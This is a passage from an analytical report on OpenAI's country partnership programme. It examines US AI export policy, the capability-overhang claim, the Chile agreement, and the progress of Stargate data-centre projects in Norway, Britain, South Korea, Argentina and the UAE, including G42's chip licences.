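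A partner could therefore provide the land and electricity, help pay for the building, and still be unable to inspect the model or insist on the newest one. OpenAI has a good reason for this, because installing a model for every paying host would be reckless if the model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. But the paper does not describe which sites would fail a review or give the partner a way to challenge the result, so a government that builds its public services around a promised model takes a risk it cannot assess in advance.

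These safeguards protect OpenAI's models from theft and unauthorised access, but they do not limit what a partner government may do with the service. Any such limit would have to come from the contract or other rules.

OpenAI published the principles that guide the country programme on 12 September 2025, four months after the launch, and linked to them from the original announcement. By then it had already announced a foreign partnership under the programme, Stargate UAE.

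### Washington's part

OpenAI offered the programme "in coordination with the US government". At the launch, Axios reported that the company would work closely with Washington to decide where its technology could go. According to the security paper, OpenAI was already talking to the officials who oversee export controls.

OpenAI promises to coordinate with the US government across the programme. It may have to do this for a data centre with advanced chips, because the exporter may need a licence. But the promise also gives Washington an informal say in deals that export law may not cover, such as a training course for civil servants, which needs no chips in the partner country.

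The government later built an export programme of its own. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 to promote exports of the American AI "technology stack", meaning every layer of an AI system from chips to applications. According to the text quoted in Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), the order's aims include extending American leadership and reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme. The department launched it on 21 October, the ninetieth day, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*.

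The department first called it the American AI Exports Program and now calls it the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". The department's export office in San Francisco was called the National AI Center when Smith (2026) described it in July in *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*, and it is now the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). The products on offer are largely the same as before the name change, and they do not include a superintelligent machine.

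The programme works through consortia, or teams of companies. Each has an "anchor member" that organises the team and submits its proposal. The anchor must be an American company with its headquarters in the United States. A standing consortium has to offer all five layers of the stack:

1. Chips, servers and other hardware.
2. Systems for collecting, preparing and labelling data.
3. AI models.
4. Security for the models and the data.
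5. Applications for a particular use, such as health or education.

A proposal must also name at least one target country or region and the foreign competition there, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. The case is generally stronger where American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. The commerce secretary decides after consulting the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office.

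Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline of 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. The list has only 19 anchor companies because some lead several consortia, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Constantin reports that OpenAI is one of the programme's "anchor partners", so it presumably leads at least one consortium.

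Most of the direct benefits go to the sellers. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes how American diplomats offer the selected packages to foreign governments and companies from what the department calls a "menu". The consortia also receive faster export licence reviews and priority when the department refers projects for federal financing. One possible source is ExportAI, a scheme that the Export-Import Bank, the government's export lender, launched in May 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

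A partner country benefits indirectly. It can choose from packages that Washington has vetted, ask American officials to help arrange a deal, and perhaps receive its chips sooner. Faster review could matter a great deal, since Mondaq mentions reports of large licensing backlogs at the Commerce Department. But the department can still refuse a license, and a referral for financing does not guarantee a loan. The department's *AI Consortia* refers to "trusted" foreign buyers, so a government also needs Washington's approval as a customer.

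The packages have to be largely American. No Chinese company may join a consortium, and the main layers must exclude Chinese technology. Hardware counts as American if at least 51% of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. The company that owns the model, or adapts an openly available one, must be at least 51% American-owned. Firms from partner countries can join a consortium, but a national AI developer, such as one in South Korea, could not ordinarily supply the model. The packages will therefore be less useful to a country that wants to develop its own models than to one that only wants to use them.

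It is not clear that OpenAI needs this help. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, pointed out in its *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) that OpenAI and other large firms were already winning major deals abroad through ordinary commercial channels. It feared that every deal would end up having to go through the programme. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worried that the programme would approve deals that industry would pursue anyway, and argued that the government should use it as economic statecraft. On either view, the programme's backing for a deal is weak evidence that the programme made the deal happen.

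ITIF also advised the department to promote the economic and security benefits of American AI and to avoid "values-based framing". OpenAI had used that kind of framing when it launched its country programme as an alternative to authoritarian AI. Buyers who want cheap, reliable software may not care about the contest between democratic and authoritarian AI, while others may ask how OpenAI applies its democratic principles to its other customers.

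The US government's view of a partner can also change after the partner signs. Singapore agreed to a partnership with OpenAI in May 2026. Six months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) listed it among five countries with a higher-than-normal risk that chips would reach unauthorised users. Chips for American companies can be exempt from the resulting licence requirement, so an American partner is now more valuable to Singapore, and companies like OpenAI have more bargaining power there.

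### How the offer changed under George Osborne

In December 2025, OpenAI appointed George Osborne, a former British finance minister, to run the country programme. The following month he and Lehane pitched it to government officials in Davos, where political and business leaders were meeting for the World Economic Forum. On 21 January 2026, OpenAI announced six new lines of work:

- **Education:** AI tools for schools and universities, training for teachers and students, and research on how AI affects learning.
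- **Health:** work with ministries and health systems to help people understand medical information and to support the delivery of care.
- **Skills:** courses and certificates that employers recognise.
- **Cybersecurity:** help for governments against scams, fraud and cybercrime.
- **Disasters:** tools to prepare for and respond to natural disasters. OpenAI was exploring a flood and drought warning system with K-water, South Korea's national water authority.
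- **Start-ups:** national accelerators and programmes for student founders.

OpenAI was still encouraging governments to build data centres in January, and Constantin reports that Osborne has courted Canada for sites. But a government could now join the programme without finding a large electricity supply or a billion-dollar investor, and small countries could take part as easily as large ones. In the January report, OpenAI did not mention China or ask partners to invest in Stargate.

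What OpenAI receives in return has also changed. A school programme brings it no computing capacity, but students and teachers learn to use its products. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) wrote that OpenAI would also work with governments through the education programme to improve its models and teaching tools, so it would gain from its partners' experience as well as their business.

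OpenAI justified the new direction by pointing to what it called the capability overhang, the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. To estimate the gap, OpenAI compared how many reasoning tokens were used by different ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all have access to the same reasoning models. Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text that a model generates while it works through a problem before answering.

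Heavy users, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. This suggests that they also sent more than twice as many messages. Across more than 70 countries with large numbers of users, the leading countries used three times as many tokens per subscriber as the lagging ones. OpenAI's employees used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber.

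These figures compare some users with others, but OpenAI defined the gap as the distance between users and the limits of the technology. OpenAI concedes that this makes its measure an imperfect proxy. Almost any product has a few customers who use it far more than the rest, so a large ratio does not by itself show that the typical customer is missing out. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to check one paragraph a day may already be getting everything she needs from it.

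More reasoning may also not mean better work. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticises the report for equating the two and for ignoring that OpenAI would benefit most from heavier use. OpenAI's evidence of a benefit includes a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. The survey relies on workers' own estimates and cannot rule out that people with more suitable jobs both use the features more and gain more from them.

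OpenAI's comparison between countries also counted only paying subscribers, so it does not measure how widely each population uses ChatGPT. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, and Osborne argued that income alone did not explain the gap. But as OpenAI acknowledges, $20 a month is a larger share of income in a poorer country, so the people who pay it there may be unusually intensive users.

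OpenAI's simpler figures are better evidence of a need for training. Among monthly active users of ChatGPT's business version, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model. Some of them would probably benefit from a course, which is a reason for a government to teach people what AI can do. But the figures don't show which company's products the government should choose or how much it should pay.

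### Counting the partners

OpenAI's first-phase goal was to "pursue" ten projects with individual countries or regions. By its own count, it passed that goal in less than nine months, with eleven partner countries by January 2026: Argentina, Australia, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Norway, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

OpenAI originally said it would deliver its offer through "formalized infrastructure collaborations", but its January descriptions include new computing capacity in only six of the eleven countries: Argentina, Australia, Norway, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In Argentina, it had only a letter of intent. The work in Estonia and Greece centred on education, with a start-up scheme in Greece as well. The German project would bring AI tools to government agencies through a cloud service run by the software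 company SAP, while the Irish and Italian projects concentrated on skills, small businesses and start-ups.

OpenAI added that its partnerships reached countries with more than 350 million people and a combined economic output of about $15.4 trillion. These totals are a poor measure of the programme's size. They include Germany's whole population and economy, for example, because of a plan for its civil service.

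Malta and Singapore joined in May 2026 and Chile in November, bringing the total to at least fourteen. Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago had also joined the education scheme by January, but OpenAI did not include them in its count of eleven countries. Including them would make the total eighteen. Democratic government does not appear to be a condition of entry, since the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan both take part.

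### Reading a deal: Chile

The agreement with Chile shows that a country may not need to sign a binding contract to become a partner. OpenAI announced it on 17 November 2026, after Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed it at a conference in California. It is a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the science ministry. Constantin describes it as a non-binding pact, so either side could presumably withdraw without paying a penalty.

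According to OpenAI, the memorandum also "sets no investment or purchasing commitment", so Chile has not agreed to buy ChatGPT and OpenAI has not agreed to spend anything in Chile.

The remaining items are exploratory. The two sides will look at using AI for the science ministry's paperwork and training civil servants to use AI safely. Start-ups could receive technical advice and mentoring. A joint team will set goals and write a first work plan, and the parties will agree later on what each will provide. Chile already has a national AI plan with 177 actions across 14 ministries, so a trial with one ministry's paperwork would be a small addition.

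Unlike the launch offer of May 2025, the agreement with Chile includes no data centre, no customised ChatGPT for citizens, no jointly financed fund and no investment in Stargate. Only the possible help for start-ups resembles part of the original offer, and it comes without capital. Chile still counts as one partner, the same as a country with a large data centre under construction.

The American SI Exports Program backs the agreement, but this backing need not involve money either. Selection for the programme gives a company access to government support but does not award it a contract. OpenAI's new status under the programme probably did little to produce the deal, because the Commerce Department named the first consortia only the day before OpenAI announced the agreement. American officials may have helped earlier, however.

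Singapore's agreement with OpenAI is also a memorandum of understanding, but it is more specific than Chile's. According to the Singaporean government's announcement, MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*, OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million, and a laboratory is at the centre of the partnership. Anyone can later check whether the laboratory opened and how much OpenAI spent. Chile's agreement will have nothing comparable to check until the joint team produces its work plan.

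## Data-centre deals: what was promised and what was built

Of the Stargate data centres OpenAI has announced outside the United States and the Gulf, Norway's has made the most visible progress. It is under construction, but Microsoft has rented the chips, and OpenAI has no reported contract with the owner. OpenAI has paused its British project and is still negotiating in South Korea and Argentina.

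### Stargate Norway

OpenAI announced Stargate Norway in July 2025 as its first European data-centre project under OpenAI for Countries. The site is outside Narvik, north of the Arctic Circle. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out the chips inside them, would design and build it. Nscale and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, expected to own it through a 50/50 joint venture, and OpenAI hoped to be one of the first customers. Although OpenAI announced the project under a programme for countries, it did not name the Norwegian government as a partner and wrote only that it would talk to officials about working together.

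The partners planned 230 megawatts of capacity, hoped to add 290 more, and aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. The site would run on renewable power. Aker and Nscale would work to give Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access, and spare capacity would go to customers across northern Europe.

OpenAI wrote only that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", which expresses interest but does not commit the company to renting any chips. It did not announce an offtake agreement of the kind a developer can borrow against.

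In April 2026, Microsoft agreed to rent another 30,000 chips from Nscale at Narvik, where it had already committed $6.2 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had held talks about capacity at the site but had not reached an agreement with Nscale. Microsoft will start renting the additional chips in 2027, ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports. In March 2026, Aker and Nscale announced that they were folding their joint venture into Nscale, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder.

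OpenAI told ITPro that it was "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and would work with Microsoft to get computing power there. That may well happen, but it differs from the arrangement OpenAI announced. OpenAI would be one of Microsoft's many cloud customers and would probably have less influence over how Nscale expands the site.

Construction is going ahead, but later than planned. By September 2026 the contractor Hent had signed a contract for three buildings totalling 100 megawatts, had started work and expected to finish in 2027, according to Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*. That is 43% of the planned 230 megawatts. Valle (2026), in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*, also gives 2027 for the first data centre at Narvik, so the target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 cannot be met. Fenstad calls OpenAI a customer at the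 site, which conflicts with Bloomberg's account from April unless Fenstad means capacity that OpenAI will get through Microsoft.

### Stargate UK

OpenAI and the British government signed a memorandum of understanding in July 2025. OpenAI labelled its commitments "non-binding", according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. The commitments included exploring the use of AI in public services, developing British AI capability and researching security.

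In September, during President Trump's state visit, OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK. It was meant to run OpenAI's models in the UK for public services, national security work and regulated industries such as finance, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Nscale said OpenAI would "explore offtake of up to 8,000 Nvidia GPUs" in the first quarter of 2026 and might later take 31,000.

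Dividing the Norwegian plan's 230 megawatts by its 100,000 chips gives 2.3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. At that rate, the 8,000 chips in the first British phase would need about 18 megawatts, and 31,000 chips would need about 71. The first British phase was therefore about 8% of the size of the first Norwegian one. The ratio is rough because some generations of chip draw more power than others, but even at twice the power per chip, the first British phase would have needed less than 40 megawatts.

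Nscale named only one site, Cobalt Park in north-east England, which has about 35 megawatts of data-centre capacity. In April 2026 Computer Weekly found no planning applications or construction work to add capacity.

OpenAI announced on 9 April 2026 that it was pausing Stargate UK. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes its statement that it would "continue to explore Stargate UK" and go ahead once regulation and the cost of energy allowed long-term investment. OpenAI gave no date for going ahead. The first quarter had already ended, and OpenAI had not gone through with the chip lease, according to Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs*.

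Industrial electricity costs more than four times as much in Britain as in Norway or the United States, The Next Web reports. Nscale has contracts for electricity at Narvik at 3 to 4 US cents a unit, compared with a European average of 10 cents, according to Infobae's *Cómo un remoto pueblo del Ártico se transformó en epicentro mundial* (2026), which draws on reporting by *TIME*.

Energy prices explain a decision not to expand in Britain better than a decision not to start there. If British power cost 30 cents a kilowatt-hour, a high figure that favours OpenAI's explanation, running 18 megawatts all year would cost about $48 million, compared with roughly $6 million at the Narvik rate. That difference is small for a company that had raised $122 billion the month before. With 31,000 chips, it would grow to around $165 million a year.

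OpenAI complained about the cost of energy, not the wait for a grid connection, but the wait may be the bigger problem. Requests for British grid connections rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025. A developer can build a data centre in 18 to 24 months, but a connection takes three to eight years. Microsoft pulled out of another Nscale data centre, a £2 billion project at Loughton in Essex, after the date for grid power slipped to the 2030s (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*). Microsoft was not preparing to list its shares and had been willing to be the main tenant, so its withdrawal is better evidence of British power problems than OpenAI's statement.

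OpenAI's complaint about regulation was largely about copyright. The British government first favoured letting AI developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner objected. After protests from musicians and other artists, it dropped that plan in March 2026 without settling on another. The Next Web argues that a British data centre could expose OpenAI to British law on training data. The risk seems modest for Stargate UK, because OpenAI wanted the site for running models it had trained elsewhere. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that blaming regulation was "laughable", since other European countries have similar copyright disputes. He suspected the causes were energy costs, wider economic risks and overstretched investment plans.

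Bloomberg Law linked the pause to OpenAI's efforts to rein in spending before a stock-market listing. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the British government, made the same connection and suggested that OpenAI might also be pressing ministers for clearer support. OpenAI was also cutting back elsewhere. It had once promised $1.4 trillion of infrastructure but now forecast $600 billion by 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*. In March, OpenAI and Oracle had reportedly dropped an expansion of the Abilene campus in Texas, which British power prices and copyright law would not have affected. ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project* mentions financing concerns as one cause.

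OpenAI kept its cheaper British plans, which were to open its largest research hub outside the United States in London and to continue its work with public services. This fits a shortage of money for infrastructure better than a general objection to doing business in Britain.

### South Korea

In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with South Korea's science ministry and preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK, whose businesses include two of the world's main memory-chip makers. The agreements covered data centres in South Korea and a supply of memory for Stargate, with projected demand of 900,000 wafers a month. Wafers are the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) describes the figure as a production target, not a binding order.

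In February 2026, 공 reported in *오픈AI, 삼성전자·SK하이닉스와 협력 가속화…한국 데이터센터 3월 착공* that construction would begin in March through a joint venture of OpenAI, Samsung and SK hynix, SK's memory-chip company. The companies planned two data centres, in South Jeolla province and the city of Pohang, with an initial capacity of 20 megawatts. At the Norwegian ratio of chips to megawatts, that would power about 8,700 chips, so the first phase would have been about as small as Britain's.

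The partners were still in talks by September. Kim Kyung-hoon, who runs OpenAI's Korean business, said that the project was taking longer than expected because the data centre OpenAI now needed was somewhat different from the one it had in mind in October 2025. In *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려*, 안 (2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI was discussing with several Korean companies how to process users' questions inside the country. ServerNews' *Firmus развернёт для OpenAI ИИ ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026) describes the Korean project as on pause and attributes this to the lack of a site with enough power and water.

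OpenAI has a strong reason to keep negotiating, because its data centres everywhere need high-bandwidth memory. Samsung has sold all it can make in 2027, and SK hynix has firm contracts or continuing talks for everything it will produce through 2029. Altman met executives of both groups in South Korea at the end of October 2026, and they have more bargaining power over him than Nscale did.

### Argentina

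The Argentine plan is far larger. OpenAI's October 2025 letter of intent with the Argentine developer Sur Energy is for a site in Patagonia of up to 500 megawatts, with an expected investment of around $25 billion and the first 100 megawatts expected in 2027, according to The Next Web's *Tech companies are scouting Argentine Patagonia for AI data centres, Reuters reports*. The largest data centre in Latin America today has a capacity of 61 megawatts, according to LM Neuquén's *¿Por qué la Patagonia lidera el negocio de la IA en Latinoamérica?*.

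President Milei's government presented the project as a joint venture with OpenAI, but OpenAI did not plan to spend "a single peso", according to Buenos Aires Times' *OpenAI inks 'intent' but holds back cash* (2025). Sur Energy therefore has to find the money. It is a new company, which Corporate Knights' *OpenAI selects Argentina for its first data centre in Latin America* calls little-known, but it has signed memoranda with two large power producers, Central Puerto and Genneia.

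Eight months after the announcement, Infobae's *Clima de Negocios* (2026) reported little public progress. The developers had looked at land near the Limay river in Neuquén province, and two executives insisted the project was still alive. In September Sur Energy was still working with the province to identify a site and had no definitive contract, according to Infozona's *Patagonia atrae mega data centers de IA*, which relays a Reuters report. TechRadar's *OpenAI targets Argentina's freezing Patagonia* reports that the region also lacks the data links a modern data centre needs. Sur Energy now seems unlikely to have 100 megawatts running in 2027.

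### The projects compared

The table converts between chips and megawatts at the Norwegian ratio of 2.3 kilowatts per chip.

| Country | Announced | Partners | Announced size | Legal form | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | July 2025 | OpenAI, Nscale, Aker | 230 MW and 100,000 chips by end of 2026; later 520 MW | OpenAI's expression of interest; planned Nscale–Aker joint venture | Under construction, due 2027; Microsoft is a tenant |
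| United Kingdom | September 2025 | OpenAI, Nscale, Nvidia | 8,000 chips (about 18 MW), rising to 31,000 (about 71 MW) | Non-binding memorandum with government; plan to "explore" offtake | Paused in April 2026, no restart date given |
| South Korea | October 2025 | OpenAI, Samsung, SK | Two sites, initially 20 MW (about 8,700 chips) | Memoranda; planned joint venture | Delayed, talks continuing |
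| Argentina | October 2025 | OpenAI, Sur Energy | Up to 500 MW (about 217,000 chips) | Letter of intent | No final contract or financing |
| Australia | By January 2026 | Unconfirmed | New computing capacity, size unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Germany | By January 2026 | OpenAI, SAP | AI tools for government agencies; computing capacity unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| India | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

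OpenAI's January 2026 list of eleven partner countries included Australia and Germany but not India. Progress on the projects in all three countries is unconfirmed, so only the first four projects can help explain why some advance and others stall.

### Power, grid connections and money

The Narvik project had cheap electricity, a host country with about a gigawatt of spare power, and a tenant that had committed billions of dollars. Each stalled project lacked at least one of these.

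A good energy supply is not enough to get a data centre built. Patagonia has wind, hydropower and gas, but Sur Energy still has no final contract. At Loughton, having a tenant was not enough without a grid connection. Even Norway is running short of connections. Nscale wants up to a gigawatt for another site in the Helgeland district, but Valle reports that the queue for power is already so full that someone would have to drop out.

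Financing seems to be the hardest part, because the electricity supply is only a small share of the cost. Infozona reports that Pampa Energía, an Argentine power company planning a different data centre in Neuquén, estimates that the electrical infrastructure for 500 megawatts would cost about $900 million. That is less than 4% of the $25 billion that Sur Energy's project of the same size might need. Much of the rest would go on chips, which become outdated within a few years, so an investor needs a tenant who will pay enough rent before then. In Norway, Britain and Argentina, OpenAI proposed to be that tenant and left other companies to build the site. A signed contract would have been its most useful contribution, but none has been reported in any of the three countries.

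OpenAI does sign such contracts elsewhere. On 8 September 2026 the Australian company Firmus announced a multi-year deal to supply OpenAI with capacity from two data centres in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre capacity*. Firmus, whose investors include Nvidia, was worth more than $10.5 billion at its last fundraising and already runs data centres in Australia and Singapore. The report mentions neither the Malaysian government nor Stargate. OpenAI may find it easier to buy from an established supplier than to wait for a national project to find land, power and investors.

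A builder with a signed contract still faces some risk. *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Microsoft gave up an option to more than double its contract at Nscale's Texas data centre. The *Financial Times* put the option's value at tens of billions of dollars. Microsoft's existing contract at the site still stands.

### Were the announcements hedged from the start?

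One explanation for the gap between promise and result is that OpenAI never committed itself. It said that it "welcomes the opportunity" in Norway and would "explore" renting chips in Britain, and it signed only a letter of intent in Argentina. It used this language before any of the projects had run into trouble.

The British timetable supports this reading. OpenAI was to consider taking 8,000 chips within about six months of the announcement, but it had signed no lease by then. The queue for grid connections had already reached 125 gigawatts three months before the announcement, so it should not have surprised anyone involved.

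OpenAI's defenders can reply that circumstances changed. Britain abandoned its original copyright plan in March 2026. OpenAI lowered its spending forecast, and its engineers wanted a different kind of data centre in South Korea. Companies normally explore a project before signing a contract, and OpenAI described its European projects as "early-stage" in the Norwegian announcement.

Norway is the best case for comparing the two explanations. Nscale was the developer in both Norway and Britain, and power was much cheaper in Norway, but OpenAI still did not sign there. British energy prices and copyright law cannot explain that. Microsoft may have offered Nscale better terms, or OpenAI may have preferred to get the capacity through Microsoft rather than make a long commitment of its own. Either way, OpenAI could drop the site because it had promised so little.

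The two explanations fit together. OpenAI kept its commitments loose so that it could pause or renegotiate them at little cost when money became tighter or its needs changed. Such hedging is ordinary business practice. The publicity was more misleading than the contracts. OpenAI wrote that it was "launching Stargate Norway" when it had not agreed to rent anything there, and the Argentine government advertised a $25 billion investment that nobody had financed.

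The host country carries more of the risk. Britain made the north-east one of its AI Growth Zones, where the government helps developers with planning, grid access and, from 2027, energy costs. If officials reserve land or a grid connection for a project that stalls, other developers cannot use it in the meantime, and a company that has only agreed to explore the site owes the government nothing.

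## The United Arab Emirates as first partner

OpenAI announced its first deal under OpenAI for Countries on 22 May 2025, fifteen days after launching the programme. The partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classes it as "Not Free". The project, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi, more than four times the size of the data centre first planned in Norway. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the country programme as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships".

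### What the partners agreed

A week earlier, President Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, had announced a much larger site, the UAE–US AI Campus. It was to cover ten square miles near Abu Dhabi and eventually reach five gigawatts of capacity, powered by nuclear, solar and natural gas. Stargate UAE would be the first gigawatt, and the partners expected 200 megawatts of it to start running in 2026.

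SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025) describes the partners' roles. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips in its GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies the network and its security. SoftBank is also a partner, but its role isn't stated. G42 also funds the project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*. The cost is $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. OpenAI's European and Argentine projects lacked a partner like G42, which had the money and political backing to start building immediately.

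The UAE also promised to match every dollar it put into Stargate UAE and the wider campus with a dollar for US AI infrastructure, including Stargate, according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025). Axios' source thought the total could reach $20 billion, with $8 billion to $10 billion going to each country. If Emirati investors pay the whole $30 billion that Reuters reports for the first gigawatt, a full match would be at least three times the US investment that Axios' source expected. This is the clearest example of the bargain in OpenAI's security paper, under which a foreign partner helps pay for data centres in the United States.

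OpenAI added that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". The Decoder reported this as free access, but OpenAI's announcement mentions no price. OpenAI also wrote that the cluster could provide computing capacity within a 2,000-mile radius, reaching up to half the world's population.

### G42, Huawei and the chip licences

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. By 2023 G42 was working with Microsoft and OpenAI, but it also used infrastructure from Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company under US sanctions. Fortune (2023) reported that Biden administration officials pressed G42 to cut its Chinese ties. From October 2023, American exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to parts of the Middle East. According to ThePrint, US officials feared that restricted chips would reach China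 through the region, and G42 was a focus of that concern.

G42 announced in December 2023 that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, explained that "we cannot work with both sides" (Confino, 2023). In April 2024, Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, called the investment a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei (Fortune, 2024).

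In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached China and improved the range of its air-to-air missiles. Two sources told the newspaper that the technology had gone to Huawei first, according to Middle East Eye. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, adds that Huawei reportedly passed it to the Chinese military. The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025) notes that G42 called the claims "false and defamatory". The allegation rests on unnamed sources and concerns events before G42's break with its Chinese suppliers, so it does not show that the company broke its later promise. If the allegation is true, though, American officials knew about it when they agreed to let G42 build one of the largest AI sites outside the United States.

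The May 2025 agreement between the two governments allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. At the Norwegian project's 2.3 kilowatts per chip, a year's worth of chips would need about 1.15 gigawatts of power, slightly more than Stargate UAE's full capacity. The US was slow to grant export licences. The first ones covered American companies with data centres in the UAE and excluded G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

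G42 received its own authorisation on 19 November 2025, less than four weeks after the missile report. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, and gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance. At the Norwegian ratio of power to chips, 35,000 chips would need about 80 megawatts. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a unit containing two processors, and if the limit refers to those units, they would need about 160 megawatts. Either way, the licence allowed too few chips to use the first 200 megawatts.

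Washington removed that limit on 10 July 2026. The Federal Register lists who in the UAE may now receive advanced chips without a licence:

- Government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces.
- OpenAI, Oracle and six other American companies, with their subsidiaries.
- G42 and a related company, Core42, until 6 April 2027.

State-owned companies are not on the list. The bureau can extend the approval for G42 and Core42, but if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the April deadline, they must apply again. The rule does not explain how a company controlled by the Emirati national security adviser would become American. Everyone on the list is still subject to separate controls on forbidden users and uses.

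The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the change by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran), and its commitment to stopping the diversion of American technology. The bureau did not mention how the UAE is governed.

### What the partners have built

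Construction moved quickly at first. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reported in December 2025 that more than 5,000 workers were on site and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026. He also said the UAE then had only a "couple of thousand" chips.

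On 9 May 2026 the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived and more were on the way. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) quotes him saying the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon".

The third quarter ended without any public confirmation that they had. In October, the consultant Andrea Zanon wrote in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed and that everything beyond it existed only as plans. On 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a press-wire article, still described the 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year". The partners therefore appear to have missed Mubadala's date but could still meet the original one. In October 2025, G42 expected to need about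 three years to finish the full gigawatt.

Electricity is less of an obstacle than it was in Britain. Zanon puts the UAE's total consumption in 2025 at 173 terawatt-hours, including about 3 for data centres. One gigawatt of data centre capacity running at full load all year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours, nearly three times that amount, and the full campus would add about a quarter to national demand. The UAE is building a solar and battery plant to supply one gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a one-gigawatt gas plant for data centres. State-backed companies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together, so an Emirati developer does not have to wait years behind unrelated projects, as one might in Europe or the United States.

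### A data centre within range of Iran

The site is at risk of Iranian attack, unlike the Norwegian and British sites. After the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, its attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

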